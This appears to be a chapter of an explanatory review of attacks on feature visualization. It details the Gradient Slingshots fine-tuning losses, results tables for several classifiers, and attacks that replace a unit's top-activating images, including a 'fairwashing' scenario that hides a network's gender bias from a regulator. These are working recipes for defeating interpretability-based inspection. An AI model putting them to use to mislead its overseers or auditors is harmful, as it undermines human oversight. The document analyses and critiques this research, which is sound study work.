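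The width of the tunnel also matters, because a run that leaves the direct line can recover as long as it stays in the tunnel. On this hill, Adam's first step would change both coordinates by the same amount, although the target is twice as far away in the second. If a run continued diagonally until its first coordinate matched the target's, it would arrive at $(20, -15)$. That is about 2.2 away from the direct line but still inside the tunnel, which extends 4 to either side. The slope there points straight to the target along the second coordinate.

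The trained network can't match the table exactly, because its output is a probability between 0 and 1, and the quadratic rises by $\frac{0.025}{2} \times 125 \approx 1.56$ between the start and the target. The actual slope therefore has to be too gentle somewhere along the route. This need not stop the ascent, since a gentler slope in the right direction only makes the run take longer. The published picture of the unit's response after fine-tuning shows a curved surface like the quadratic in the tunnel, while the responses to the training points are largely unchanged. Bareeva and colleagues report that a run from the slingshot zone converges to the target.

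### Training the slope into the network

Fine-tuning has to give the unit its new slope in the tunnel and keep its old responses to photographs. Bareeva and colleagues use one training term for each purpose. The manipulation loss compares the unit's slope with the wanted one at $N$ points drawn at random from the tunnel:

$$\mathcal{L}_M(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q \in U} \big\lVert \nabla f^\theta(q) - \gamma\,(q^t - q) \big\rVert^2$$

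$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f^\theta$ is the unit's response with those weights, and $U$ is the set of sampled points. In the two-dimensional example, the wanted gradient at the start is $(0.125, 0.25)$. If the network's gradient there were $(0.025, -0.05)$, the difference would be $(-0.1, -0.3)$, and this point would contribute $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1$ to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce such differences over the whole tunnel. Bareeva and colleagues compare this to training physics-informed neural networks to satisfy a differential equation from physics. Here, the equation is the one for the gradient of $\phi$.

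The computation is demanding. The loss already contains a derivative of the unit's response with respect to the input, and training needs the derivative of that with respect to the weights. Because such second-order training can be difficult in some architectures, Bareeva and colleagues also offer a version that compares the response itself with the height of the hill:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{act}}_M(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q \in U} \left( f^\theta(q) - C + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert q^t - q \rVert^2 \right)^2$$

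This activation-based loss needs only ordinary backpropagation, but it controls the slope less directly. Suppose the response follows the right hill except for a ripple that deviates by at most 0.01 and repeats every 0.1 units along the route. The ripple adds no more than 0.0001 to the average error, but its slope reaches about 0.63, more than twice the intended slope at the start of the two-dimensional example. The combined slope would point backwards in places, and a run with small steps could get stuck on a ripple.

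Bareeva and colleagues found the activation-based loss less effective in convolutional networks. They used it for vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them together. One was a weapon detector, in which they made the visualization of the direction for assault rifles show a penguin. Fine-tuning on a single graphics processor took about one minute for one transformer and five for the other. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with the gradient-based loss took about three hours, though the runs also differed in the amount of data and the number of passes through it.

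The preservation loss compares the network's activations before and after the change on a set $X$ of training images:

$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) = \frac{w}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \big(f^\theta(x) - f(x)\big)^2 + \frac{1-w}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \big\lVert g^\theta(x) - g(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The list $g(x)$ contains the activations of the unit's layer, so the right-hand sum penalizes changes anywhere in that layer. The left-hand sum counts the manipulated unit separately, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, that unit contributes only one of the 1,000 squared differences per image in the right-hand sum, even though the manipulation loss acts directly on it and is most likely to disturb it.

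If the preservation loss were exactly zero, the later layers would receive the same input as before for every image in $X$, and the network would give the same answers. This is stricter than keeping the predicted labels, because a network can change many of its activations and still assign the same label. But the requirement applies only to one layer and only to the images in $X$. The layers before it can change their computations as long as the result is the same. For ImageNet, Bareeva and colleagues found that using between 0.1% and 10% of the dataset as $X$ preserved the original activations well enough. In the two-dimensional example, they used 15,000 random points around the origin as $X$ instead of the training points.

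The complete training objective is a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_M(\theta)$$

The constant $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 keeps the network close to the original and leaves the visualization mostly unchanged. Lower values give the manipulation more influence but preserve the network's behavior less well. The two losses do not have equal influence at 0.5, because one measures squared activations and the other measures squared slopes, whose size depends on the attacker's choice of $\gamma$.

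Bareeva and colleagues found that very low values of $\alpha$ make the copies of the target worse. They suspect that training with such values changes the unit's response so drastically that new local maxima appear far from the target, where the ascent can get stuck.

### Why a local maximum is enough

Gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, so the attack only needs to make the target image a local maximum of the unit's activation and make activation rise along a path to it from the optimizer's usual starting point. Other inputs can still activate the unit more strongly.

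The gradient-based loss doesn't constrain the height of that summit. If a unit's activation on its best photographs is 12, the summit at the target could have a height of 3, and the ascent would still end there because the slope is zero. In contrast, the silent units of Geirhos and colleagues took effect only at activations higher than nearly all photographs produce. In the two-dimensional example, the summit can't be much higher than the response to ordinary data, since the unit's output never exceeds 1 and the trained network presumably already gives points of the positive class a probability close to 1.

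In the 2024 versions, the optimizer could jump between two separate balls and reach the target at a lower activation than it started with. Bareeva and colleagues observed that the unit's responses in the two balls follow the same quadratic except for the constant $C$, which can differ because the loss compares only slopes. In a connected tunnel with the right slope throughout, the response must keep rising from the start to the target, but it can still be higher elsewhere.

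The ideal function $f^*$ keeps all of the unit's original maxima outside the tunnel, so an ascent that starts in a different region could still reach one of them. Fine-tuning does not guarantee this for a real network, because the two losses cover only the training images and the tunnel, and the unit's response can change anywhere else.

Fine-tuning is less dependable when it raises a unit's response near the target image without creating a path that leads the optimizer there. ProxPulse, the fine-tuning attack in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, raises the response in a ball around the target. Bareeva and colleagues point out that it does not connect this ball to the region where visualization begins, so gradient ascent has no theoretical guarantee of reaching it.

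## How well does fine-tuning toward a chosen image work, and what limits it?

The convergence proof for Gradient Slingshots assumes a unit whose slope is exactly right throughout the tunnel, but fine-tuning only approximates that slope. Bareeva and colleagues therefore measured how close the visualizations come to the target. They fine-tuned five classifiers, from a six-layer network for handwritten digits to a large vision transformer. In each, they manipulated an output unit, which gives the score for one class, because its meaning is already known. They then visualized the unit 100 times from different random starts and averaged the results.

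### Copies in small networks, fragments in large ones

For the two smallest networks, Bareeva and colleagues produced the visualizations using gradient ascent with clipping and no random distortions, which is close to the case the proof covers. For the other three, they used Adam and random distortions.

The table gives each value before and after the attack. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images position by position. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no shared structure. Both similarity columns compare the visualization with the target image.

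| Network and training images | Class | Target | Accuracy | SSIM | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network, MNIST digits (28 × 28 pixels) | zero | a cross | 99.67% → 98.98% | 0.04 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 photographs (32 × 32) | cat | the word "FAKE" | 86.33% → 85.15% | 0.03 → 0.33 | 0.74 → 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet photographs (64 × 64) | gondola | a combine harvester | 71.89% → 71.40% | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.64 → 0.75 |
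| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs (224 × 224) | wolf spider | a Dalmatian with a tennis ball | 76.13% → 75.13% | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.69 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet photographs (224 × 224) | broccoli | sea lions on rocks | 76.97% → 76.06% | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.51 → 0.50 |

Bareeva and colleagues describe the results for the two smallest networks as near-perfect copies. Judging by the SSIM values, the cross is a much closer copy than the word "FAKE", although the word is also easy to recognize. In ResNet-18, the visualization has the colours and general layout of the harvester photograph, along with some cloud-like textures.

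The ResNet-50 picture contains a Dalmatian's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the tennis ball, but arranged differently than in the photograph. This explains why CLIP similarity rises while SSIM does not. Bareeva and colleagues attribute the loss of layout to how convolutional networks treat position. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, and ResNet-50 averages each channel over the whole image before its last layer. An eye near the edge therefore raises a class score about as much as an eye in the middle, so the gradient contains little information about where the eye should go.

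The vision transformer, ViT-L/32, shows roughly the opposite pattern. Its visualization has the composition of the target, with figures resembling sea lions in a rocky scene against a blue background, but little of its detail. Transformers represent layout better because they retain each patch's position. The attack obscured what the unit detects but did not reproduce the target photograph, and the measurements only weakly support a resemblance. Neither SSIM nor CLIP similarity between the images improved, but the visualization's similarity to a caption about sea lions on rocks rose from 0.23 to 0.29, and its similarity to a caption about broccoli fell from 0.28 to 0.25.

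To show that they had not selected an unusually easy unit, Bareeva and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiment on the first ten output units, again using the Dalmatian as the target. CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.49–0.57 to 0.65–0.72, and accuracy again fell by about one percentage point or less. For example, accuracy was 75.23% after they manipulated the tench unit and 75.46% after they manipulated the ostrich unit. All ten classes are fish or birds and the target never changed, so the experiment shows that the attack works on many units, but not that it works equally well for every pairing of unit and picture.

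### The trade-off in ResNet-50

The attacker sets the balance between preserving behavior and changing the picture with the constant $\alpha$. Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with many values of $\alpha$, kept the other settings fixed, and visualized the "wolf spider" unit 100 times for each value. This table shows results for some of these values. The last column gives the similarity between the visualization and a caption describing a Dalmatian.

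| $\alpha$ | Accuracy | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS to target (lower is closer) | Similarity to caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 76.13% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 76.07% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 75.77% | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.64 | 75.13% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 71.52% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 52.09% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 21.97% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
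| 0.05 | 0.21% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.27 |

Two unrelated pictures can have a CLIP similarity of about 0.5 (first row), so 0.69 is a substantial increase but still far from the 1.0 of an exact copy. Results varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.03 in these three measures.

The visualization changes abruptly between $\alpha = 0.70$, where it is about as far from the Dalmatian as before the attack, and $\alpha = 0.64$, where it has already gained most of its eventual similarity. A plausible reason is that the optimizer has to get through the whole tunnel. If the slope is wrong anywhere along the route, the run can end at some other maximum. Once the slope is right along the whole route, nearly all runs succeed.

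At 0.64, the attack lowers accuracy by one percentage point, or 500 more errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. That drop is larger than with either of Geirhos and colleagues' methods but smaller than with ProxPulse, which Bareeva and colleagues tried on the same unit. Going down to 0.50 lowers accuracy by another 3.6 points and makes LPIPS worse, while CLIP similarity rises only from 0.69 to 0.72, so the range of useful values is fairly narrow.

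The same filters process photographs and visualization inputs, so a change that corrects the slope in the tunnel also alters responses elsewhere. This can lower accuracy, although in theory it need not, because the tunnel lies mostly away from photographs. The preservation loss can limit these side effects only for the images it includes. For ResNet-50, those images came from 64 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the classes left out, but no published experiment has isolated this effect.

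The reported standard deviations come from repeated visualizations of one fine-tuned network, so they do not measure how much the result would vary if the attacker repeated the fine-tuning. The ResNet-18 results suggest that this variation could matter. The attack should do less damage at higher values of $\alpha$, but accuracy was 70.30% at $\alpha = 0.999$, 69.50% at 0.997 and 71.40% at 0.995. The main ResNet-18 experiment used 0.995, so its loss of only half a percentage point may be partly luck.

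Fine-tuning could also disturb the visualizations of units that the attacker did not mean to change. To check this, Bareeva and colleagues visualized the first ten output units of the ResNet-50 with the manipulated "wolf spider" unit. For each unit, they measured the CLIP similarity between a reference picture and 100 pictures from the original network, then did the same with 100 pictures from the manipulated network. The average similarity differed by no more than 0.03 between the two networks for nine of the ten units. For "hammerhead", it fell from 0.95 in the original network to 0.82 in the manipulated one, where the pictures also varied more from run to run. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that the attack leaves other units unaffected, but "hammerhead" is an exception.

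### Why extreme settings fail

At $\alpha = 0.90$, the training objective penalizes the side effects on photographs more than it rewards a better slope in the tunnel, so the picture hardly changes.

Fine-tuning also fails when nearly all the weight is on the manipulation. This failure is harder to explain than the one at the other extreme, because such a weighting might be expected to give the best copy. One possible cause is the new local maxima that Bareeva and colleagues suspect. In their two transformers, too many fine-tuning steps also made the picture worse, which they likewise attribute to drastic changes in the units' responses.

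They also suggest that the network needs its original features to represent the target. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet already has units that respond to spotted fur, eyes and patches of green. Fine-tuning can make the "wolf spider" score depend on these units in the tunnel, which is much easier than building a Dalmatian detector from nothing. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the network classifies photographs hardly better than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time, so the units that could have represented parts of a Dalmatian have probably stopped working too.

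The digit network is a useful comparison because a cross is simple enough to represent without such features. Some of the lowest values of $\alpha$ gave its closest copies of the cross. At $\alpha = 0.005$, LPIPS was 0.03, compared with 0.15 before the attack and 0.11 in the main experiment, but accuracy had fallen to 52.52%. The network still produced the picture after losing much of its ability to classify, which fits the idea that ResNet-50 depends on its existing features while the digit network can do without them. Results at intermediate values were erratic. At $\alpha = 0.5$, LPIPS was 0.29, so the visualization was further from the cross than before the attack, even though higher and lower values both gave good copies.

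The values of $\alpha$ are not comparable across networks. The main experiments used 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.995 for ResNet-18. In ResNet-18, lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95 reduced accuracy to 39.10% and left the picture almost as far from the harvester as at the start. Bareeva and colleagues list the computing time needed to find a suitable value as a limitation of the method.

### Small networks lose far more accuracy

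Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 versions of VGG, a family of simple layered convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 to test how much network size matters. They combined four depths, from 11 to 19 layers, with four widths. The first layer has 8 filters in the narrowest networks and 64 in the widest, and the later layers scale in proportion. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so at each depth the widest network has roughly 64 times as many weights as the narrowest.

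The goal in every network was to make the visualization of the "cat" unit show a photograph of a goldfish. Each cell below gives the LPIPS distance between the visualization and that photograph, averaged over 100 runs, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Depth | 8 filters | 16 filters | 32 filters | 64 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shallowest) | 0.17, −50.84 | 0.08, −23.20 | 0.04, −10.16 | 0.03, −4.93 |
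| B | 0.10, −45.01 | 0.07, −37.62 | 0.04, −5.19 | 0.02, −3.05 |
| C | 0.08, −38.19 | 0.03, −10.28 | 0.04, −4.64 | 0.04, −2.23 |
| D (deepest) | 0.14, −30.47 | 0.04, −9.78 | 0.03, −4.20 | 0.02, −2.29 |

The claim that accuracy stays nearly the same is false for the small networks. Half of the 16 networks lost more than 10 percentage points, and the narrowest lost between 30 and 51. Even if the smallest network had started at 86.33%, the accuracy of the first experiment's VGG-9 (the widest network at depth A), it would have ended below 36%. Anyone who tested such a network on ordinary photographs would notice that something was wrong. Only the widest networks both closely reproduce the chosen image and lose less than 5 points at every depth.

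Width has a clearer effect on the visualization than depth. At depth A, LPIPS improves steadily as the network gets wider, falling from 0.17 to 0.03. Among the narrowest networks, it improves from depth A to depth C and then worsens at depth D. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that "shattered gradients" may be responsible. In very deep networks without shortcuts between layers, the gradients for two similar inputs can have little in common. This makes training harder in general, and especially for an attack that tries to give the gradient a smooth, regular pattern over a whole region. Greater depth did reduce the loss of accuracy in most cases.

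These figures probably overstate how much accuracy a small network must lose, because all 16 networks used the same $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ separately for each network might have preserved more accuracy, perhaps with a poorer picture. The widest network at depth A lost 4.93 points here but only 1.18 in the experiment with the word "FAKE", which used a higher $\alpha$ but also a different target and different training settings.

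### Some pictures are easier to show than others

The proof works for any target image, but some images may be harder for a trained network to represent. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on the "gondola" unit of ResNet-18. They changed only the target image, using ten pictures in the main experiment and three more in an extended version. The visualizations used random distortions.

Uniform grey was a poor target. The runs also start at grey on average, so the tunnel from start to target shrinks to a single ball, and the fine-tuning shapes the slope only for images very close to grey. A random distortion can move the image out of the ball, and the optimizer then follows a slope that the attacker never trained. An attacker would therefore find it harder to make a unit look blank, as if it detected nothing, than to make it look like an animal.

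A uniform pink image and a sketch of a dog, both unlike the photographs the network was trained on, also gave poor results. Photographs worked best, and it made no substantial difference whether the network had seen them in training, so an attacker can use pictures from outside the training set. Several of the visualizations, including those aimed at a tiger, a nail and a cockatoo, contained fine repetitive patterns. These are common in unmanipulated visualizations too, so the patterns would not necessarily arouse suspicion.

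The visualization came closest to the target image when the target was a photograph of a bird on water whose outline resembles a gondola. Bareeva and colleagues think this worked so well because the unit already responded to similar shapes and surroundings. If so, a unit's visualization is easiest to change into an image that shares something with what the unit detects. The evidence comes from only one unit in one fairly small network, and one photograph isn't enough to tell which of its properties helped.

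The fooling circuit had the opposite restriction, since natural-looking pictures were the ones it could not reliably display.

### How a network can store a picture

Bareeva and colleagues propose that the attack's success depends on whether the network can memorize the target. For a unit's activation to peak at the target, the unit has to distinguish the target from every other image nearby, including slightly altered copies. Convolutional networks are not built to do this, because their filters pick out patterns that help with classification and their pooling layers discard much of the information about where those patterns were.

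The hypothesis includes two ways around this obstacle. A network can store the picture directly in its early filters if it has many of them and they are large relative to the image. A first-layer filter covers about 3% of the image (5 by 5 pixels) in the digit network, just under 1% in the CIFAR-10 networks, and about 0.1% in ResNet-50. The copies are correspondingly best in the digit network and worst in ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues' *Mona Lisa* filter is the extreme case, since it covers the whole image.

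This comparison is weaker than it looks because the networks with the best copies also had the easiest test: their visualizations used no random distortions, and two of their targets were a plain cross and a single word. The 16 VGG networks provide better evidence because they all had the same training images, target and visualization method, and the wider ones still produced better copies. But wider networks have more filters in every layer, so this result supports the idea that capacity matters without showing that the early filters store the target image.

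Fine-tuning can also use what a network's middle layers already represent. Images with similar content tend to produce similar activations there, and fine-tuning can place the maximum that the optimizer seeks at the activations the target produces. The optimizer then finds an image with those activations, which need not be the target itself. In the weapon detector, for example, the visualization showed a different penguin from the one in the target photograph, but of the same species and with a similar pose and background. This would also explain the scattered parts of a Dalmatian in ResNet-50, the rocky scene in ViT-L/32, and the success of the bird that resembled a gondola.

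All of this evidence is indirect, because it comes from the quality of the pictures rather than from examining the weights. If the hypothesis is right, an attacker targeting a large classifier can control the subject of the visualization more reliably than its exact appearance.

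## Can the real images that most activate a unit be changed too?

Someone who distrusts synthetic visualizations can look instead at the real images that most activate a unit. Gradient Slingshots and the added units of Geirhos and colleagues are meant to leave unchanged which images these are, but Nanfack and colleagues used adversarial fine-tuning to change them. They posted a preprint in June 2023, and the version published at the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024 reports the same attack results and adds a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. Three of the researchers had presented a workshop paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Feature Visualization Methods*, in 2022, according to the bibliography ML Anthology.

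The attacker has to change how the unit responds to real photographs, not just to inputs unlike any photograph. The network must still classify those photographs as before. But top-activating images show very little of a unit's behavior, which helps the attacker. An inspector typically looks at five or ten photographs per unit, out of more than a million in ImageNet's training set.

### The shared objective

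All three attacks by Nanfack and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of a manipulation loss $\mathcal{L}_A$ and a preservation loss $\mathcal{L}_M$:

$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_A(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_M(\theta)$$

Here a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the attack, whereas in Gradient Slingshots it gives more weight to preservation. The preservation loss is a distillation loss, which trains one network to imitate another's outputs. If the original network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$ and the fine-tuned network gives it $p'_c$, the loss for one image is

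$$-\sum_c p_c \log p'_c$$

The distillation loss is smallest when the original and fine-tuned networks give the same probabilities. Suppose the original network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A fine-tuned network that gives the same probabilities has a loss of about 0.80, and one that gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of about 0.89. Both choose the same class, so the distillation loss measures a change that accuracy misses.

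The loss covers only the network's final output, so the unit's own layer can change as long as the later layers still produce the same probabilities. Gradient Slingshots penalizes changes within that layer, which would hinder an attack meant to change activations on photographs.

### Push-down: suppressing the current top images

The push-down attack drives a channel's response to its current top images toward zero, so that other images take their place. For a layer with $J$ channels, the manipulation loss is

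$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{x^* \in T_j} \lVert f_j(x^*) \rVert^2$$

where $T_j$ contains the ten training images that most activate channel $j$ in the original network, and $\lVert f_j(x^*) \rVert^2$ measures the channel's response to one of them. The attacker doesn't choose the replacements.

Nanfack and colleagues ran most of their experiments on AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, Conv1 to Conv5. They first attacked a single channel, which replaced its top images with images of different things and lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. But switching the channel off would also satisfy the attack's loss, and doing so lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. So they then attacked every channel in a layer at once. Switching off a whole layer would stop all information from reaching the later layers, so this attack has to keep the layer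 working.

Conv5 has 256 channels, so the push-down loss there applies to at most 2,560 different images, or 0.2% of the training set. The distillation loss opposes it and applies to the whole training set.

### Push-up: lifting decoys to the top

In the push-up attack, the attacker chooses what the inspector will see. Nanfack and colleagues took 100 random images of one class, goldfish, as decoys and tried to make them the top-activating images of every channel in the layer. The loss compares each decoy $x^*_p$ with each training image $x_i$:

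$$\mathcal{L}_A = \sum_{j,\,p,\,i} \max\!\big(0,\; \lVert f_j(x_i) \rVert^2 - \lVert f_j(x^*_p) \rVert^2\big)$$

Suppose a channel responds to a decoy image of a goldfish with 20 and to three other images with 35, 25 and 12. The first two exceed the goldfish by 15 and 5, and the third adds nothing, so the total is 20. Fine-tuning can reduce this total by raising the response to the goldfish or by lowering the responses to the first two images. Once a decoy outranks an image, that pair no longer affects the training, so the attack does not require removing the channel's other responses entirely.

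If this succeeded completely, every channel in the layer would look like a goldfish detector, and the inspector would learn nothing about how the channels differ.

### Results by layer

Nanfack and colleagues introduced a score called CLIP-δ to measure how much the content of the top images changed. It takes the average CLIP similarity among a channel's original top images, subtracts their average similarity to the new ones, and divides the result by the average similarity between the channel's original top images and those of the other channels. If these three averages were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, the score would be $(0.80 - 0.65)/0.60 = 0.25$. If the new images were only as similar to the original ones as other channels' images are, the score would be $(0.80 - 0.60)/0.60 \approx 0.33$.

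The table gives averages over all channels in the layer. AlexNet's accuracy before the attacks was 56.5%.

| Layer | Attack | CLIP-δ | Kendall tau | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet Conv1 | push-down | 0.043 | 0.682 | 56.1% |
| AlexNet Conv2 | push-down | 0.056 | 0.612 | 56.3% |
| AlexNet Conv3 | push-down | 0.127 | 0.573 | 56.1% |
| AlexNet Conv4 | push-down | 0.205 | 0.548 | 56.2% |
| AlexNet Conv5 | push-down | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2% |
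| AlexNet Conv5 | push-up | 0.150 | 0.654 | 56.3% |
| AlexNet Conv5 | fine-tuning without attack | 0.001 | 0.969 | 56.5% |
| EfficientNet, a late layer | push-down | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5% |

Accuracy is almost the same in every AlexNet row, partly because Nanfack and colleagues adjusted the weight of the attack during training to limit the drop in accuracy to about half a percentage point. The effect of depth therefore appears in CLIP-δ, which is nearly six times as high in Conv5 as in Conv1. In the row without an attack, fine-tuning alone hardly changes the top images.

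The researchers ran the push-down attack on EfficientNet, a more recent and more accurate classifier than AlexNet. The attack removed all five original top images in the randomly chosen channels they displayed. The published paper reports similar findings for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

In Conv5, the push-down attack affected channels very differently. Before the attack, channel 9 responded most to terriers, a file and a chest of drawers. Afterwards, its top images were barrels, a space heater and a saltshaker, and its Kendall tau was 0.072. In channel 170, green snakes, a tree frog and a police van replaced four peacocks and a bell pepper, and the Kendall tau was 0.639. Channel 170's new images may still be informative, since most show green animals and the channel may have responded to green all along.

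The push-down attack changed the channels' responses to many photographs that it did not target, although Nanfack and colleagues interpret Kendall tau values like 0.639 as a sign that only some of the images, including the original top ones, changed rank. Ignoring ties, the Conv5 average of 0.530 means that about 24% of all pairs of images switched order, compared with 1.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is much more than the attack requires, since moving the top ten of 10,000 images to the bottom would switch only 0.2% of pairs.

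### Images outside the training set

The fine-tuning used ImageNet's training images, so the network could have learned to suppress those particular images. Nanfack and colleagues therefore also looked at each channel's top five images from the validation set. After the push-down attack, every channel they checked had lost at least one of its original top five, and most had a new image in first place. The channels that lost all five had a low Kendall tau and a high CLIP-δ. The attack therefore did more than make the network memorize the training images, but its effect was weaker than on those images, where all of the original top five disappeared. An inspector with photographs that the attacker did not use would probably still see some of what the channel originally detected.

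The goldfish attack generalized better. In one random sample of ten Conv5 channels, eight had at least one goldfish among their top training images, and in several of them most of the top five were goldfish. In another ten channels, every channel had at least one goldfish among its top five training images and its top five validation images, with similar numbers in both sets. Images that share traits with goldfish also rose in the ranking. The channels seem to have learned to respond to goldfish-like images in general, which would explain why the attack also works on goldfish that the network never saw during fine-tuning.

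The average CLIP-δ is lower for push-up than for push-down, perhaps partly because the score can be low even when the images have obviously changed. In channel 170, goldfish replaced peacocks and other images in five of the six displayed places, but CLIP-δ was only 0.070.

Some channels showed no goldfish, and the push-down attack had little effect on early layers. Bareeva and colleagues therefore overstated the results when they later summarized this work as showing that fine-tuning can manipulate top-activating images arbitrarily.

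### Why early layers resist

The top images of Conv1 and Conv2 show colours, edges and textures, and this changes little after the attack. Nanfack and colleagues offer two explanations. An attack on a channel can change only that channel's filter and the layers before it. A Conv5 channel has four earlier layers whose weights can change to separate its current top images from the rest, while a Conv1 channel has none. A Conv1 filter is also a simple template of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours. If it detects blue edges, the fine-tuning can't make it ignore the blue edges in ten particular photographs and still respond to blue edges elsewhere.

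The other explanation is that every later layer depends on the information the early filters extract. Changing these filters drastically could destroy information that later layers can't recover, which the distillation loss would penalize heavily. If Conv5 changes, only the fully connected layers after it have to adapt.

Kendall tau in Conv1 is nevertheless only 0.682, well below the 0.969 that fine-tuning without an attack gave in Conv5. The order of the images changed considerably even though their content did not. One possible reason is that many photographs contain the same colours and edges and activate a Conv1 channel about equally, so a slight change to the filter is enough to reorder them.

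### The whack-a-mole problem

An attack on a whole layer could appear to succeed without hiding anything. Suppose channel 1 detects terriers and channel 2 detects peacocks. If fine-tuning swapped their weights and their connections to the next layer, the network would give exactly the same outputs. Each channel's top images would have changed completely, but an inspector of the whole layer would still find one terrier detector and one peacock detector. Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem.

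They test for it by comparing each channel's original top images with the new top images of all the other channels. For channel $j$, the CLIP version of the test is

$$\text{CLIP-W}_j = \frac{\max_{i \neq j} C(\text{old } j,\ \text{new } i)}{\max_{i \neq j} C(\text{old } j,\ \text{old } i)}$$

where $C$ is the average CLIP similarity between two sets of top images. The denominator is necessary because some channels resembled each other before the attack. Suppose the closest other channel originally had a similarity of 0.70 to channel $j$, and channel $j$'s top images have an average similarity of 0.85 to one another. If the channel's role moved intact to another channel, the numerator would become 0.85 and the score would rise to 1.21. Scores of 1 or less suggest that the role has not moved.

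The average scores for the push-down and push-up attacks were between 0.962 and 0.996. Nanfack and colleagues also examined channel 193 of Conv5 as a difficult case, because after the attack channel 163's top images were similar to channel 193's original ones. Channel 193 still scored 0.991, because channel 90 had resembled it at least as closely in the original network.

A second score, Kendall-τ-W, compares the channels' rankings of images instead of their top images. The 2023 preprint by Nanfack and colleagues defines it as a ratio of the same kind, but the published values do not fit that definition. A network that has hardly changed should score about 1, yet the one fine-tuned without an attack scored 0.058. The values can still be compared with each other. Conv5 scored 0.048 after push-down and 0.011 after push-up, both slightly below that baseline, so this score also gives no evidence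 that roles moved. Conv1 scored highest, at 0.302, which Nanfack and colleagues attribute to redundancy among its original channels.

They concede that the metrics may be imperfect and that validating them would require inspecting every channel. Both scores also compare channels only in pairs, so they could miss a role that fine-tuning had spread across several channels.

### Fairwashing

Fairwashing means making an unfair model look fair by manipulating its explanations. Nanfack and colleagues describe a scenario in which a regulator examines the top-activating images of units in a company's network and notices that some units respond mainly to pictures of men. The company has a dataset with gender labels, which the regulator lacks, and uses it to fine-tune the network so that the top images look more balanced while the network's decisions remain as unequal as before.

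Their first idea was to equalize the highest activations of the two groups, but this did not carry over to new images, because it considered only the extreme end of each distribution. They instead made the two distributions as a whole more similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_A = \lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \rho_0 - \rho_1 \rVert^2$$

The lists $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ contain each unit's average response to the two groups, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ contain the averages of the squared responses. If a unit's average response is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, and the averages of the squares are 13 and 5, the unit contributes $2^2 + 8^2 = 68$ to the loss. When the loss is zero, each unit's responses have the same average and the same spread for both groups. If the distributions also have similar shapes, about the same share of each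 group exceeds any high threshold, so neither group is overrepresented among the top images relative to its size in the dataset.

Nanfack and colleagues took the labels from about 14,000 annotated, ImageNet-related photographs of people, using three quarters for the attack and the rest for testing. They attacked 200 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer together, so that a bias could not move from one to another. To find units related to people, they used MILAN, a tool that writes a short description of a unit from the images that activate it most, and selected units whose descriptions contained words such as "faces", "skin" or "person".

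The difference between the two groups' distributions on the test images shrank drastically, especially for the most biased units. The researchers measured the balance of the top images by dividing the smaller group's count by the larger group's, so 6 women and 24 men would give 0.25. After the attack, fewer units had a low balance and more had a high one. The balance among unit 800's top 30 images nearly doubled.

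The network's decisions hardly changed. The table covers the three ImageNet classes that describe people. The prediction gap is the difference between the genders in how often the network predicts the class, and the recognition gap is the same difference among only the images that show the class. Both are in percentage points.

| Class | Prediction gap | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball player | 3.38 → 3.14 | 76.92 → 73.07 |
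| Bridegroom | 2.67 → 1.90 | 12.34 → 12.34 |
| Scuba diver | 0.28 → 0.24 | 5.26 → 5.26 |

Accuracy on ImageNet was 56.45% before the attack and 56.56% after it. The distillation loss preserved the unfairness along with everything else in the network's outputs, although the objective had no term specifically for preserving it.

Nanfack and colleagues describe the differences in the table as relative changes of at most 1% and 4%, but this is true only if they mean percentage points. The prediction gap for bridegrooms fell by 0.77 percentage points, or 29% of its original size. All the gaps that changed became smaller, so the attack may have made the network slightly fairer. The test is too small to be sure, since the change in the recognition gap for baseball players is about what a single image would cause in a group of 26.

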